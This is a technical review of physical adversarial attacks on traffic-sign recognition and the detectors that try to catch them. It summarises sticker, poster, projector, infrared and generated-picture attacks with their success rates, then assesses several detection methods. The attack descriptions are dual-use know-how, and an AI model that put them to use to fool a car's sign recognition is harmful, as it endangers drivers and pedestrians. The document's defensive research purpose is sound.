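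| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Target label | Success in the laboratory | Success from the moving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster resembling a faded sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | Not given |
| Abstract black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

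These figures are dated. Both classifiers were small networks with 32 by 32 pixel inputs, and LISA-CNN classified only 91% of its clean test images correctly. More recent comparisons have found such networks easier to fool than general-purpose ones.

When the abstract stickers fooled LISA-CNN, its confidence in the wrong label was between 37% and 79%. GTSRB-CNN's confidence was above 85% in 10 of the 12 positions where the attack succeeded. An attack detector that flags low confidence would therefore have a fair chance of catching these stickers on LISA-CNN, but a much smaller chance on GTSRB-CNN.

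The researchers also cropped every image by hand before classifying it. When they used partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the abstract stickers produced the target label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still misread the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, so looser cropping mainly reduced the attacker's control over which wrong label they gave.

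### The dispute over cropped signs

A car has to find a sign before it can read it, so Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested whether RP2 could also fool object detectors. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, they ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 photographs and videos. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the published photographs. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones.

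Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why testing on hand-cropped signs is a poor substitute for testing a real system. Tight cropping and resizing remove most of the effect of distance and angle, which RP2 was supposed to withstand. The attacker has fewer pixels to overcome in a 32 by 32 image than in the YOLO version they describe, where each prediction uses at least 64 by 64. An object detector may also use the area around a sign, which a tight crop removes.

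Their most important point is that object detectors place rectangles inaccurately. A common test accepts a rectangle if its overlap with the true one is at least half of the total area the two cover, so a rectangle of the right size can be off by a third of the sign's width and still pass. A pattern that works only in the centre of the crop would then often fail.

This was good evidence that the RP2 signs didn't transfer to these object detectors, but weaker evidence that object detectors are hard to attack, because RP2 had computed its patterns against two small classifiers and never against YOLO. Lu and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet fooled an object detector with a physical sign, and that finding a pattern that could, or proving that none exists, was an important open problem.

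The RP2 researchers responded before the end of the year with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), which announced stickers and posters that fooled YOLO but left out the algorithm. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) gave the full account in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. YOLO v2 divides the frame into 361 cells and predicts five rectangles for each, so a hiding attack has to suppress the stop sign in all 1,805 rectangles. The new loss was therefore the highest stop-sign probability in any rectangle. The program also moved and rotated the sign at random during the search, because the first patterns had failed when the sign changed position in the frame. Another new term in the loss favoured smooth patterns, which worked from farther away than speckled ones.

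The researchers began filming each altered sign from 30 feet away and continued until it left the frame. They computed the patterns to fool YOLO v2 and ran the same kind of test on Faster R-CNN to see whether the patterns would fool it too.

| Object detector | Change to the stop sign | Frames with no stop sign found, indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2 | Two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
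| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Two stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The published results include no comparable figure for an unaltered sign. Some of the misses may not have been caused by the attack, since the sign was partly out of view in some frames. Even so, the difference between indoors and outdoors is large, especially for the stickers tested on Faster R-CNN. An early appearing attack, which used stickers on a wall and a cupboard, was less reliable. It made YOLO v2 report nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video, from within 10 feet.

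In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. Their program therefore pushed all the proposed regions towards the wrong label together. It changed only the red part of the stop sign, not the white lettering. As a better control, they drove towards each altered sign with a real one next to it. Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame. It recognised the altered sign in one of 405 frames with one pattern, and in none of the 445 and 367 frames with the other two.

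The attacker had less control over what the object detector reported instead. The first pattern was meant to make Faster R-CNN label the sign as a person, which it did in 190 frames, but it detected nothing in 214. In the indoor photographs, all three patterns failed at 60 degrees, an angle that Chen and colleagues had not simulated. Their untargeted pattern also transferred badly, as six of seven other object detectors still detected the stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs.

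Lu and colleagues were therefore right that fooling a classifier on cropped signs is weak evidence of being able to fool an object detector, but attackers who targeted an object detector directly could fool it. A successful hiding attack leaves no rectangle around the sign to crop, so an attack detector that examines only crops gives no protection against it, however well it judges crops. A test on physical attacks should take its crops from the object detector and count the frames in which no crop appears.

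### What each kind of attack changes

Physical attacks differ in what they alter and in the conditions they need.

| Kind of attack | What it changes | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker patches | Part of the sign's surface | Detail blurs with distance, and the stickers stay up for anyone to notice |
| Whole-sign posters | The entire face of the sign | The attacker has to cover or replace the sign |
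| Sign-like pictures | Another surface, such as a billboard or the back of a van | The picture must resemble a sign to the network but not to people |
| Shadows | The brightness of part of the sign | A shadow can only darken, and it depends on the light source |
| Projected visible light | Colour and brightness anywhere on the sign | People can see the light, and bright surroundings weaken it |
| Projected infrared light | What the camera records, but not what people see | The camera must be sensitive to infrared, and daylight weakens the effect |

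Stickers and posters give testers the most repeatable images because they look the same from day to day. Light-based attacks can vanish before anyone inspects the sign, so testers have to record the lighting with each image.

### Altered logos, edge patches and generated pictures

An attacker can start from something other than a traffic sign. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered company logos and blank signs until a classifier labelled them as traffic signs. This works because a classifier gives every picture some label. In drive-by tests, both these pictures and altered traffic signs fooled the classifier more than 90% of the time. A program found the signs in the video, which is closer to a real system than cropping by hand. But it looked for circles, so the result is weak evidence about object detectors that learn from examples.

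*DARTS* also describes a sign with a lenticular surface, which shows different pictures from different angles. A driver could see one speed limit while the camera, mounted elsewhere in the car, records another. The attacker needs no knowledge of the classifier, because it correctly reads the sign in the camera's image. An attack detector that searches the crop for strange patterns would probably find nothing, because the crop shows an ordinary sign.

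Researchers have recently put more effort into disguising their attacks. *The Outline of Deception*, from December 2025, describes an untargeted attack that places a patch in a thin ring around the edge of a sign and leaves the digits or symbol uncovered. The ring's width is 4% of the image's shorter side, and the ring covers less than 10% of the pixels on average. A neural network generates the pattern. It is trained to lower the classifier's average score for the correct label across random rotations, sizes and brightness levels, and is penalised for colours and textures that differ from the rest of the sign.

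On digital images from TSRD, a dataset with 58 sign classes, the peak success rate ranged from 80% on ResNet50 to 92% on MobileNet. The researchers then printed patterns computed against GTSRB-CNN and photographed them. GTSRB-CNN misclassified the signs in 78.3% of cases, and three other networks did so in 43% to 52%. All four networks had classified the clean prints correctly from the same positions, so the pattern caused the errors.

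The prints were only A4 size, though, and the camera was at most 1.5 metres away. A stop sign would look about as large from 5 metres, but a car needs to read it from much farther away. Even over this short range, the attack succeeded less often as the distance grew. In a 32-pixel crop, the ring would be little more than one pixel wide, so the attack may well be less effective when a car approaches a real sign. The claim that people would overlook the ring is also uncertain, because it is based on image-similarity scores rather than on asking people.

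Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, did ask people. Their appearing attack, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions. One part of the objective rewards pictures that an object detector identifies as the chosen sign. Another removes features that would let a person recognize the sign, such as the word "STOP". Both parts are necessary. In simulation, the success rate on the stop sign was 0.9% without the first part and 88.6% without the second, but pictures made without the second often contained the word, so a driver would see a stop sign.

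The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them from up to 30 metres away. Averaged over all conditions, the object detector reported the intended sign in 83.3% of frames. For the stop sign, the rate was 85.4% in sun, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. For a speed limit of 5 km/h, it stayed above 96% in all three lighting conditions. The stop-sign posters also worked on six other object detectors, with average rates between 64% and 100%. DiffSign also fooled the sign recognition of two production cars. Tests on cars need separate discussion because cars combine many frames.

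Of the 121 people in the user study, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for an actual one. Only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life. Many people would therefore find it odd, but these figures don't show whether they would notice it from a moving car.

Attack detectors are usually tested by comparing clean signs with manipulated versions of the same signs. This method fits DiffSign poorly because its generated pictures have no original sign. They are more naturally compared with ordinary posters and logos that the object detector mistakes for signs, but a test set made only of real signs contains none of these.

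### Shadows, projectors and infrared lamps

In a shadow attack, the attacker searches for the shape of a dark area that changes the classifier's output. The attack needs no unusual colours, and shadows on signs are common. In the digital comparison from *The Outline of Deception*, a shadow attack on ResNet18 succeeded about as often as PGD and the edge patch, but on average it changed the pixel values about three times as much as the edge patch did. A real shadow would also move with the sun, so an attacker who relied on sunlight would have the right shape for only a limited time.

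A projector gives an attacker much finer control. *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2020) shone computed patterns onto stop signs and tested them against both object detectors and sign classifiers. An attacker can switch the pattern on for one car and off for the next, and can spread it over the entire sign instead of a single patch. Covering the entire sign helped the attack evade SentiNet, which detects attacks by looking for the behaviour typical of localised patches. Training on such attacks was a better defence and reduced their effectiveness by up to 80%. The attack's main weakness is that anyone nearby can see the light.

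Infrared light avoids this problem because people can't see it, but many camera sensors detect it. Car makers often leave out the filter that would block it because the filter makes the camera work less well in the dark. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, a paper at the NDSS security conference in 2026, describes an attack in which an infrared lamp casts a pattern of squares onto a sign. The search for the pattern needs only the classifier's confidence scores. It starts with squares in random places, moves some of them in each round, and keeps the new arrangement if it brings the classifier closer to the error the attacker wants.

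The program also has to predict the colours that the camera will record. Infrared light mostly raises the red values, with smaller effects on green and blue. For each colour channel c, the paper models the new value as

IR_c = VIS_c + ρ_c · VIS_r

where VIS_c is the channel's value in ordinary light, VIS_r is the red value, and ρ_c is a measured factor that shrinks as the surroundings get brighter. In the physical tests, the researchers checked that a plain infrared spot without the pattern left the sign's label correct, so the errors were not just a result of the extra light.

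They then drove past the signs, starting from 30 metres away. The classifier misclassified a stop sign as the chosen speed limit in 96.3% of frames at 10 km/h and 84.5% at 30 km/h. Headlights made no significant difference from 4 to 9 metres away, partly because regulations limit how much light they may cast at the height of a sign.

The infrared attack becomes much less effective as ambient light increases. In simulations on GTSRB images, it caused stop signs to be classified as speed limits 76% of the time at 10 lux, a very dim scene, 57% at 3,000 lux, 15% at 4,000 and 1% at 5,000. The outdoor tests took place at about 1,000 lux, but Ma and colleagues measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day and 18,000 on a sunny one. The attack would therefore probably fail in ordinary daytime conditions with the same lamp. It is mainly a threat at dusk, at night and in places such as tunnels and car parks,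 so tests against it need clean signs photographed in dim light as well as GTSRB's daytime images.

### When harmless marks look like an attack

RP2's graffiti disguise works because real graffiti is common on signs, which also means an attack detector can't treat every mark as an attack. Chen and colleagues show four unusual but genuine stop signs from a public image collection, with variations such as stickers, graffiti, another language and weathering. The object detector recognised three of them with 99% confidence and the fourth with only 64%. The Faster R-CNN program that Eykholt and colleagues used in 2018 discarded detections below 80% by default, a threshold that would have excluded the fourth sign even though nobody had tried to hide it.

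These four pictures were selected, so they can't show how often harmless marks cause errors, but they fit with other evidence. Graffiti and reflections caused some of the errors on clean GTSRB images, and in the Snowball attack, white blobs misled LISA-CNN once a program had found where to put them on the sign.

A deliberate attack can also leave the label unchanged. From 5 feet straight ahead, LISA-CNN still classified the RP2 graffiti sign as a stop sign, with 40% confidence against 27% for the speed limit. Someone looking at the picture or the scores could find it hard to tell this failed attack from ordinary vandalism.

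Most physical tests compare an altered sign with a clean one, so they can't separate the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of covering part of the sign. A better control would be a sign with random stickers of the same size in the same places. This control matters less for targeted attacks, because random stickers are unlikely to make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit of 45 from every position. For untargeted and hiding attacks, where any error counts, covering the sign might explain a good part of the success.

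The same control is valuable when testing an attack detector. A detector that responds to any high-contrast mark could catch nearly all sticker attacks but also flag nearly every vandalised sign, and it would still score very well on a test set of only clean and attacked signs. Tests should therefore include signs with harmless marks as a separate group with its own alarm rate. That rate should be split by whether the classifier still read the sign correctly, since this determines whether an alarm was useful or needless.

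## Attack detectors that examine the input image

A detector that examines the input image can measure how closely the image resembles clean ones, or it can alter the image slightly and check whether the classifier's answer changes. The first method needs only the image and sometimes the classifier's label. The second requires running the classifier again on the altered image, which a closed recognition unit may not allow.

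### Reconstructing a clean sign

Sabokrou, Khalooei and colleagues (2018) introduced a reconstruction method in *Adversarially Learned One-Class Classifier for Novelty Detection*. It learns from images of a single class and consists of two networks that compete during training. (The word "adversarially" refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples.) The reconstructor R receives an image with random noise added and has to produce the image without the noise. The discriminator D receives originals and reconstructions and has to tell them apart. R trains to minimise

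L = L_D + λ‖X − X′‖²

where X is the original image and X′ the reconstruction. L_D falls as D finds the reconstructions harder to tell from originals, the squared distance keeps each reconstruction close to its original, and λ, which Sabokrou and colleagues set to 0.4, balances the two. After training, R restores images of its own class well and distorts others. When R had learned only the handwritten digit 1, for example, it badly distorted a 6 or a 7.

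Sabokrou and colleagues flag an image if D gives R's reconstruction of it a low score. They built the method to recognise unfamiliar kinds of objects and did not test it on attacks. It is probably weak against faint attacks, because R has learned to remove noise and may also remove the attack before D scores the image.

In their ALOOC method, Ferreira and colleagues instead use the reconstruction error, which measures the difference between the image and its reconstruction and so includes whatever R removed. They trained 43 models for GTSRB, one for each kind of sign. The classifier's label presumably selects the model. If the classifier labels an attacked stop sign "speed limit 80", the model for that limit has to reconstruct a stop sign, which it wasn't trained on, so the error should be large.

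The method assumes that an attack raises the error by more than the error normally varies between clean signs. Suppose that clean signs have mean squared errors between 0.002 and 0.010, depending on blur and lighting. An FGSM attack with a budget of 8/255 adds about 0.001 if R removes the whole change, since (8/255)² ≈ 0.001. Reading a limit of 30 as 80 adds little more, because the two signs differ in only one digit. If 2% of the pixels differ by 0.5, the misreading adds 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005. Either increase could leave the error within the range for clean signs. A sticker that changes 10% of the pixels by 0.5 adds 0.025, which is easy to notice, but harmless graffiti of the same size would add about as much.

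Halving the perturbation budget ε divides the added error by four, so detection rates can drop sharply. *Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports that MagNet, an earlier attack detector based on reconstruction error, caught 100% of FGSM images at ε = 32 but only 3% at ε = 16.

The threshold matters as much as the model. Ferreira and colleagues set it, for each class, at the average reconstruction error during training. If the clean images' errors are spread evenly around that average, half of the clean images exceed the threshold. A few very large errors would raise the average and reduce that share, but the false alarm rate would still depend on how the errors are distributed, not on a choice by the builder. On GTSRB, ALOOC flagged 22% of the clean signs and missed 59% of those attacked with FGSM.

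### Comparing an image with sentences in CLIP

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, June 2026) describes A4D, a method that avoids training a model for every class. A4D uses CLIP, an existing network that learned from a large collection of captioned pictures. CLIP turns a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives matching pictures and sentences embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how well two directions agree, from −1 to 1.

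Krakover and colleagues wrote ten sentences that might fit a manipulated picture, such as "An image with corrupted pixels" and "An image with unnatural texture". Each new image then has ten similarities, u₁ to u₁₀. A4D compares these with the similarities of 200 clean images and combines them into one score:

s = Σ_j v_j · (u_j − m_j) / d_j

Here m_j and d_j are the mean and standard deviation of similarity j among the clean images. The weights v_j come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination that varies most among the clean images. The analysis does not determine the overall sign of the weights, so a builder has to choose it. The most natural choice is the sign that makes a higher score mean a closer match to the sentences.

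There is no obvious reason why the combination that varies most among clean images should also separate attacked images from clean ones. The case for using it is mostly empirical, and the advantage is small. In a comparison on one classifier, its average AUC was 0.925, against 0.915 for a score based on the highest of the ten similarities and 0.910 for one based on their mean.

The main tests used Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of everyday images in 200 classes, and attacks on four classifiers. Attacks with a fixed perturbation budget used 8/255. The table includes two attacks not yet described. DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary to find a very small change, and Square doesn't use the network's gradient. The average also includes two other attacks that are closely related to PGD or partly built from it.

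| Classifier under attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Square | Average AUC over seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.780 | 0.776 | 0.936 | 0.925 |
| ResNet34 | 0.947 | 0.980 | 0.863 | 0.856 | 0.956 | 0.933 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.773 | 0.786 | 0.978 | 0.925 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.628 | 0.635 | 0.982 | 0.850 |

A4D doesn't use the classifier, but its results still depend on which classifier the attacker targeted, because the same attack produces different patterns on different networks. Krakover and colleagues attribute the weak results on Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool to how the changes look in the image. CLIP responds strongly to noise, and FGSM and PGD changes resemble noise. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool put more of their changes along the edges of objects, where they blend in.

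A4D needs no attacked images to run, but its designers used some to develop it. They picked the sentences by hand based on how well they worked on a validation set, and small differences in wording mattered. "An image with noise" made the final list, while "A noisy image" barely separated clean images from attacked ones. They also compared ways of combining the similarities on attacked images. The figures for the best combination are identical to the main results for DeiT-Small, which suggests that they chose the method and tested it on the same images. The effect is probably modest because the alternatives performed similarly, but the results aren't an independent test on unseen attacks.

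These numbers may not carry over to signs. The second test collection showed road surfaces, and neither test included stickers, which don't look like noise. Most CLIP models take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so a 32-pixel sign crop would have to be enlarged sevenfold, which blurs the pixel-level pattern CLIP would need to detect. Real camera noise may also be a problem, because a photograph taken at dusk may fit "An image with noise" quite well. Krakover and colleagues say that their method assumes the clean images are representative of those it will be used on. For a car, the 200 clean images should therefore include signs at night, in rain and at a distance.

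### Classifying the image twice

*Real-Time Detectors for Digital and Physical Adversarial Inputs to Perception Systems* (2020) introduced VisionGuard, which relies on the observation that harmless changes to an adversarial image tend to shift the classifier's output more than the same changes to a clean one. VisionGuard works in four steps:

1. The classifier processes the image x and returns its softmax scores g(x).
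2. VisionGuard transforms x into x′ in a way that should leave the meaning of the sign unchanged.
3. The classifier processes x′ and returns the scores g(x′).
4. VisionGuard measures the difference between the two sets of scores and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold τ.

The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = Σ_c p_c · log(p_c / q_c)

D(p, q) is zero when the two sets of scores are identical and grows as they differ more. It generally differs from D(q, p), so VisionGuard computes both and keeps the smaller. VisionGuard therefore raises an alarm only when both are large.

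The table gives three invented examples, with scores in the order "stop", "speed limit 45" and "yield", and natural logarithms.

| Image | Scores before brightening | Scores after brightening | D(before, after) | D(after, before) | VisionGuard's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.85, 0.09, 0.06 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Stop sign with stickers that fail when brightened | 0.25, 0.70, 0.05 | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.602 | 0.573 | 0.573 |
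| Stop sign with stickers that still work when brightened | 0.10, 0.86, 0.04 | 0.13, 0.82, 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

For the stickers that fail when brightened, D(before, after) is 0.25 × log(0.25/0.75) + 0.70 × log(0.70/0.20) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.05), which equals −0.275 + 0.877 + 0 = 0.602. The stickers that still work when brightened score lower than the clean sign, so any threshold low enough to catch them would also flag the clean sign.

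*Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) sets its thresholds using AdvNet, a collection of clean signs and signs with RP2 stickers. For LISA-CNN, a threshold of τ = 0.43 caught 80% of the attacked signs and flagged 19% of the clean ones. For GTSRB-CNN, τ = 0.78 caught 95% and flagged 4%. These rates were measured on the same images used to choose the thresholds, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. The score of 0.573 in the example would trigger an alarm at the LISA-CNN threshold but not at the GTSRB-CNN threshold, so a builder who changes the classifier has to set the threshold again.

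The transformation has to suit the attack. The 2020 paper recommends light JPEG compression for digital attacks and a change of brightness or a rotation for physical ones. Compression mainly discards fine detail, such as the rapid variation between neighbouring pixels in a PGD image, but leaves a large black sticker about as intact as the sign's lettering. Brightening probably works on stickers because they depend on contrast with the surface around them, which a strong change in brightness reduces.

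RP2 averages over different lighting, which should help its stickers survive a mild brightening by VisionGuard. Kaur and colleagues used a strong brightening, set to 200 on the 0 to 255 scale. Stronger transformations break more attacks, but they also change the classifier's output on clean signs.

No one knows in advance which kind of attack a car will face. VisionGuard could run both compression and brightening and raise an alarm if either score is too high, but that would require a third classification and cause more false alarms. If each transformation flags 5% of clean signs, the two together flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how often they flag the same ones.

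Kaur and colleagues also tested brightening on a different physical-style attack, a bright patch that makes classifiers label everyday photographs "toaster". They pasted the patch into the images digitally, and VisionGuard's AUC was 0.935 on ResNet-50 and ranged from 0.849 to 0.964 on three other networks. On ResNet-50, at a slightly weaker brightness setting, a threshold of 3.6 caught 90% of the patched images and flagged 14.8% of the clean ones. That threshold is more than eight times the one for LISA-CNN.

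### Denoising according to entropy

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, also classify each image twice, but they compare only the two labels. Any change of label raises an alarm, however small the change in scores. For example, if brightening or denoising moves the top two scores from 0.48 and 0.47 to 0.47 and 0.48, the label changes and their entropy-based method raises an alarm, although VisionGuard's score would be only about 0.0002.

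Before the second classification, a filter reduces noise, and its strength depends on the image's entropy:

H = −Σ p_i · log₂(p_i)

where p_i is the share of pixels with value i, from 0 to 255. An image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1, and one in which all 256 values are equally common has an entropy of 8. For a colour image, the method averages the entropies of red, green and blue. Liang and colleagues reason that an attacker has to change a simple image, such as a handwritten digit, by a lot to fool a classifier, so a simple image needs stronger treatment.

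| Entropy | Number of shades kept | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 2 | No |
| 4 to 5 | 4 | No |
| Above 5 | 6 | Yes |

Reducing the number of shades removes small changes. With two shades, values below 128 become one shade and the rest become the other, so a change of 8 levels disappears unless it moves a pixel across that border. If pixel values are evenly spread, about 3% of pixels change shade. With six shades there are five borders, and about 16% change shade. Shade reduction alone did worse on images with high entropy, so for those Liang and colleagues added smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the average of 13 pixels in a cross 7 pixels wide and high. For each pixel, the filter keeps the reduced or smoothed value, whichever is closer to the original.

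The method caught 95.0% of 21,673 successful attacks on handwritten digits and photographs, and it wrongly flagged 2.1% of an equal number of clean images. Most of the images were digits, so the combined false alarm rate mostly reflects them. In the FGSM tests on photographs, the rate was between 8% and 9.5%. Some of these photographs were hard to classify. GoogLeNet labelled one picture of mixed fruit "pineapple" with only 20% confidence, then changed its label to "lemon" after the picture was denoised. A blurred, distant sign could easily cause the same kind of false alarm.

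### Large stickers and small crops

VisionGuard and the entropy-based method both assume that an attack is more fragile than the features the classifier uses to recognise the object. This is often true of very faint attacks. Liang and colleagues caught about 99% of Carlini-Wagner images on handwritten digits at the lowest confidence setting, and all of those on photographs. A4D did poorly on this attack. Liang and colleagues detected fewer attacks as the changes to the image grew. When the FGSM limit on photographs doubled from 1/255 to 2/255, which is still invisible to most people, the detection rate fell from 90% to 79%.

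Stickers are far outside this range. A filter strong enough to erase a sticker several pixels wide would also erase the digits on a speed-limit sign, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can hardly remove large, visible changes without damaging the picture. Kaur and colleagues tried different filters on AdvNet and found that a box of 3 by 3 pixels worked best, but on sign videos the method still did much worse on speed-limit signs than on stop signs.

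Small crops make the conflict worse. The entropy rule counts an image as complex if its pixel values vary a lot, even if it has few pixels. A colourful sign crop of 32 by 32 pixels can easily have an entropy above 5, so the method would smooth it like a large photograph. A smoothing cross 7 pixels wide spans 3% of the width of a 224-pixel photograph but 22% of the width of the crop. The strokes of a digit there may be only two or three pixels wide, so smoothing could make the classifier read a 30 as an 80, and the detector would then flag a clean sign.

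Very dark crops have the opposite problem, because if all the values fall within fewer than 16 levels, the entropy is below 4 and the method keeps only two shades. If the values are also all below 128, the crop becomes a single colour. High-quality JPEG compression is gentler, but small crops also give it less image data, since it processes images in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and a 32-pixel crop has only 16 of them. Developers of such detectors should therefore measure how often the transformation alone changes the label of clean signs, separately for each sign class and original crop size.

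Reconstruction error is suited to detecting large changes and repeated classification to detecting small ones, so Liu and colleagues combine them. They train a small autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, on clean images only. They measure its reconstruction error and the difference between the classifier's softmax scores for the original and rebuilt images. An algorithm called an isolation forest learns which pairs of these values are normal for clean images by splitting them at random. If a new pair is separated from the others after few splits, it is unusual, and the attack detector raises an alarm.

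This design makes sense against attackers who can choose how much to change the image, because a change too small to raise the reconstruction error may still be fragile enough to disappear in the rebuilt image. It also needs no attacked images for training. However, Liu and colleagues designed it for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a sign with ordinary graffiti could also have a high reconstruction error. The second measurement can't prevent that false alarm if the error alone makes the pair of measurements unusual.

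### Computing cost

The published times come from different machines, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| Attack detector | Time per image | Hardware | Stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOOC on GTSRB | 0.222 s | Laptop processor | 98.9 MB for 43 models |
| A4D | 0.009 s | Graphics card, 64 images at a time | CLIP and statistics from 200 images |
| VisionGuard | 0.018 s | Server processor | None |
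| Entropy-based method | 0.049 s | Server processor | None |

At 25 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 0.04 seconds. VisionGuard would keep up with one sign per frame, and Kaur and colleagues note that it could classify the original and transformed images in parallel. ALOOC would take more than five frames to check each sign, and it took about 30 times as long as the classifier it monitored. A4D looks fastest, but its time is an average over large batches on a powerful graphics card. A car usually has only a few sign crops to check at once, so each would probably take longer, and the car's computer would have to run CLIP as well as its other software.

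## Attack detectors that read the network's internal activations

An attack detector that reads activations stores a description of the activations that clean training images produce, and raises an alarm when a new image's activations don't fit it. For example, a network may label a stop sign with stickers on it "speed limit 45", but because most of the octagon is still visible, its middle layers may respond much as they would to any other stop sign. That response would be unusual for an image labeled "speed limit 45", so the detector could flag it.

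Carrara, Falchi and colleagues, in *Adversarial image detection in deep neural networks*, give two reasons to expect an attacked image's activations not to match its predicted label. Attack programs usually optimize only for the final label, so nothing in their objective keeps the activations normal. An attacked image also still looks like the original to a person, and activations are good for matching images that look alike. Detectors that read activations might therefore catch attacks that produce a confident wrong answer. *Learning to Verify* (2026) identifies these attacks as the weak point of output-based scores, which need less computation.

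### Boxes around familiar activations

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, build their monitor after the classifier has finished training, in three steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the activations in one layer, keeping only the images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Within each class, group similar activations into clusters.
3. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every neuron.

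The stored ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. For a new image, the monitor looks up the boxes for the label the network assigned and accepts the image if its activations lie inside any of them. An image is outside a box if even one neuron is out of range. Checking all 12,630 GTSRB test images took 9.2 seconds on a laptop, or about 0.7 milliseconds per image.

None of the images used to build the boxes can raise an alarm, but a new clean sign can. Suppose a class has 900 training images and a new sign comes from the same distribution. Each of the 901 images is equally likely to have the highest value of a given neuron, and likewise the lowest, so the new sign falls outside that neuron's range with probability 2/901, or 0.22%. The GTSRB network has 84 neurons in its last hidden layer. If they varied independently, the share of clean signs outside the box would be

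1 − (1 − 2/901)⁸⁴ ≈ 17%

Real neurons partly duplicate each other, which lowers this figure. But 900 GTSRB training images show only 30 physical signs, and a new sign may differ from them more than the calculation assumes.

Henzinger and colleagues designed the monitor to notice classes that the network had never seen, and they didn't test it on attacks.

### Which neurons switch on

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record only whether each neuron is on or off. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so a neuron counts as on if its value is above zero. The monitor stores the on-off pattern of every correctly classified training image, grouped by class. It raises an alarm if a new image's pattern isn't among those stored for the class the network assigns to it.

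A clean sign can easily produce a new pattern, so the monitor also accepts patterns within a chosen Hamming distance (the number of neurons whose states differ) of a stored one. If the stored pattern is 001 and the chosen distance is 1, the monitor also accepts 101, 011 and 000.

Cheng and colleagues tried this on GTSRB with a monitor for the stop sign only. They monitored the quarter of the 84 neurons that most influenced the "stop" score. The table shows their percentages as counts per 240 clean images.

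| Hamming distance allowed | Alarms | On images the network misread | On images it read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 8 | 71 |
| 1 | 36 | 7 | 29 |
| 2 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Raising the distance from 0 to 3 removed 66 of the 71 needless alarms and only two of the eight useful ones. For attack detection, though, all of these alarms count as false, and the test did not measure how many attacks a distance of 3 would miss.

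On-off patterns and boxes miss different changes in the activations. A sticker that drives a neuron from 2 to 20 leaves it switched on, so the pattern stays the same, but the new value would probably fall outside a box. Boxes don't record which neurons switch on together, so they can miss unusual combinations.

Storage was an early obstacle. Cheng and colleagues stored sets of patterns compactly in decision diagrams, which had a practical limit of about 200 neurons. Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory at 8 GB when they tried the method on all 84 neurons. According to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), later versions count the differing bits instead of using the diagrams.

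### A guarantee against some false alarms

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports that on a laboratory race track, tiny changes, such as in lighting, could trigger false alarms even though the training data was good enough for the driving network itself. Cheng proposes letting each training image stand for all the images close to it. A program computes the lowest and highest values each neuron could take if each input value changed by up to Δ.

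A neuron that computes 2a − b has the value 0.7 when a = 0.5 and b = 0.3. If a and b can each vary by Δ = 0.1, then a ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and b from 0.2 to 0.4, so the neuron's value can range from 0.4 to 1.0. A box monitor widens its range to include 0.4 and 1.0. An on-off monitor records "on" if the whole range is above zero, "off" if none of it is, and otherwise accepts either state. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives ranges that contain every value the neurons can take, though they may be wider than necessary.

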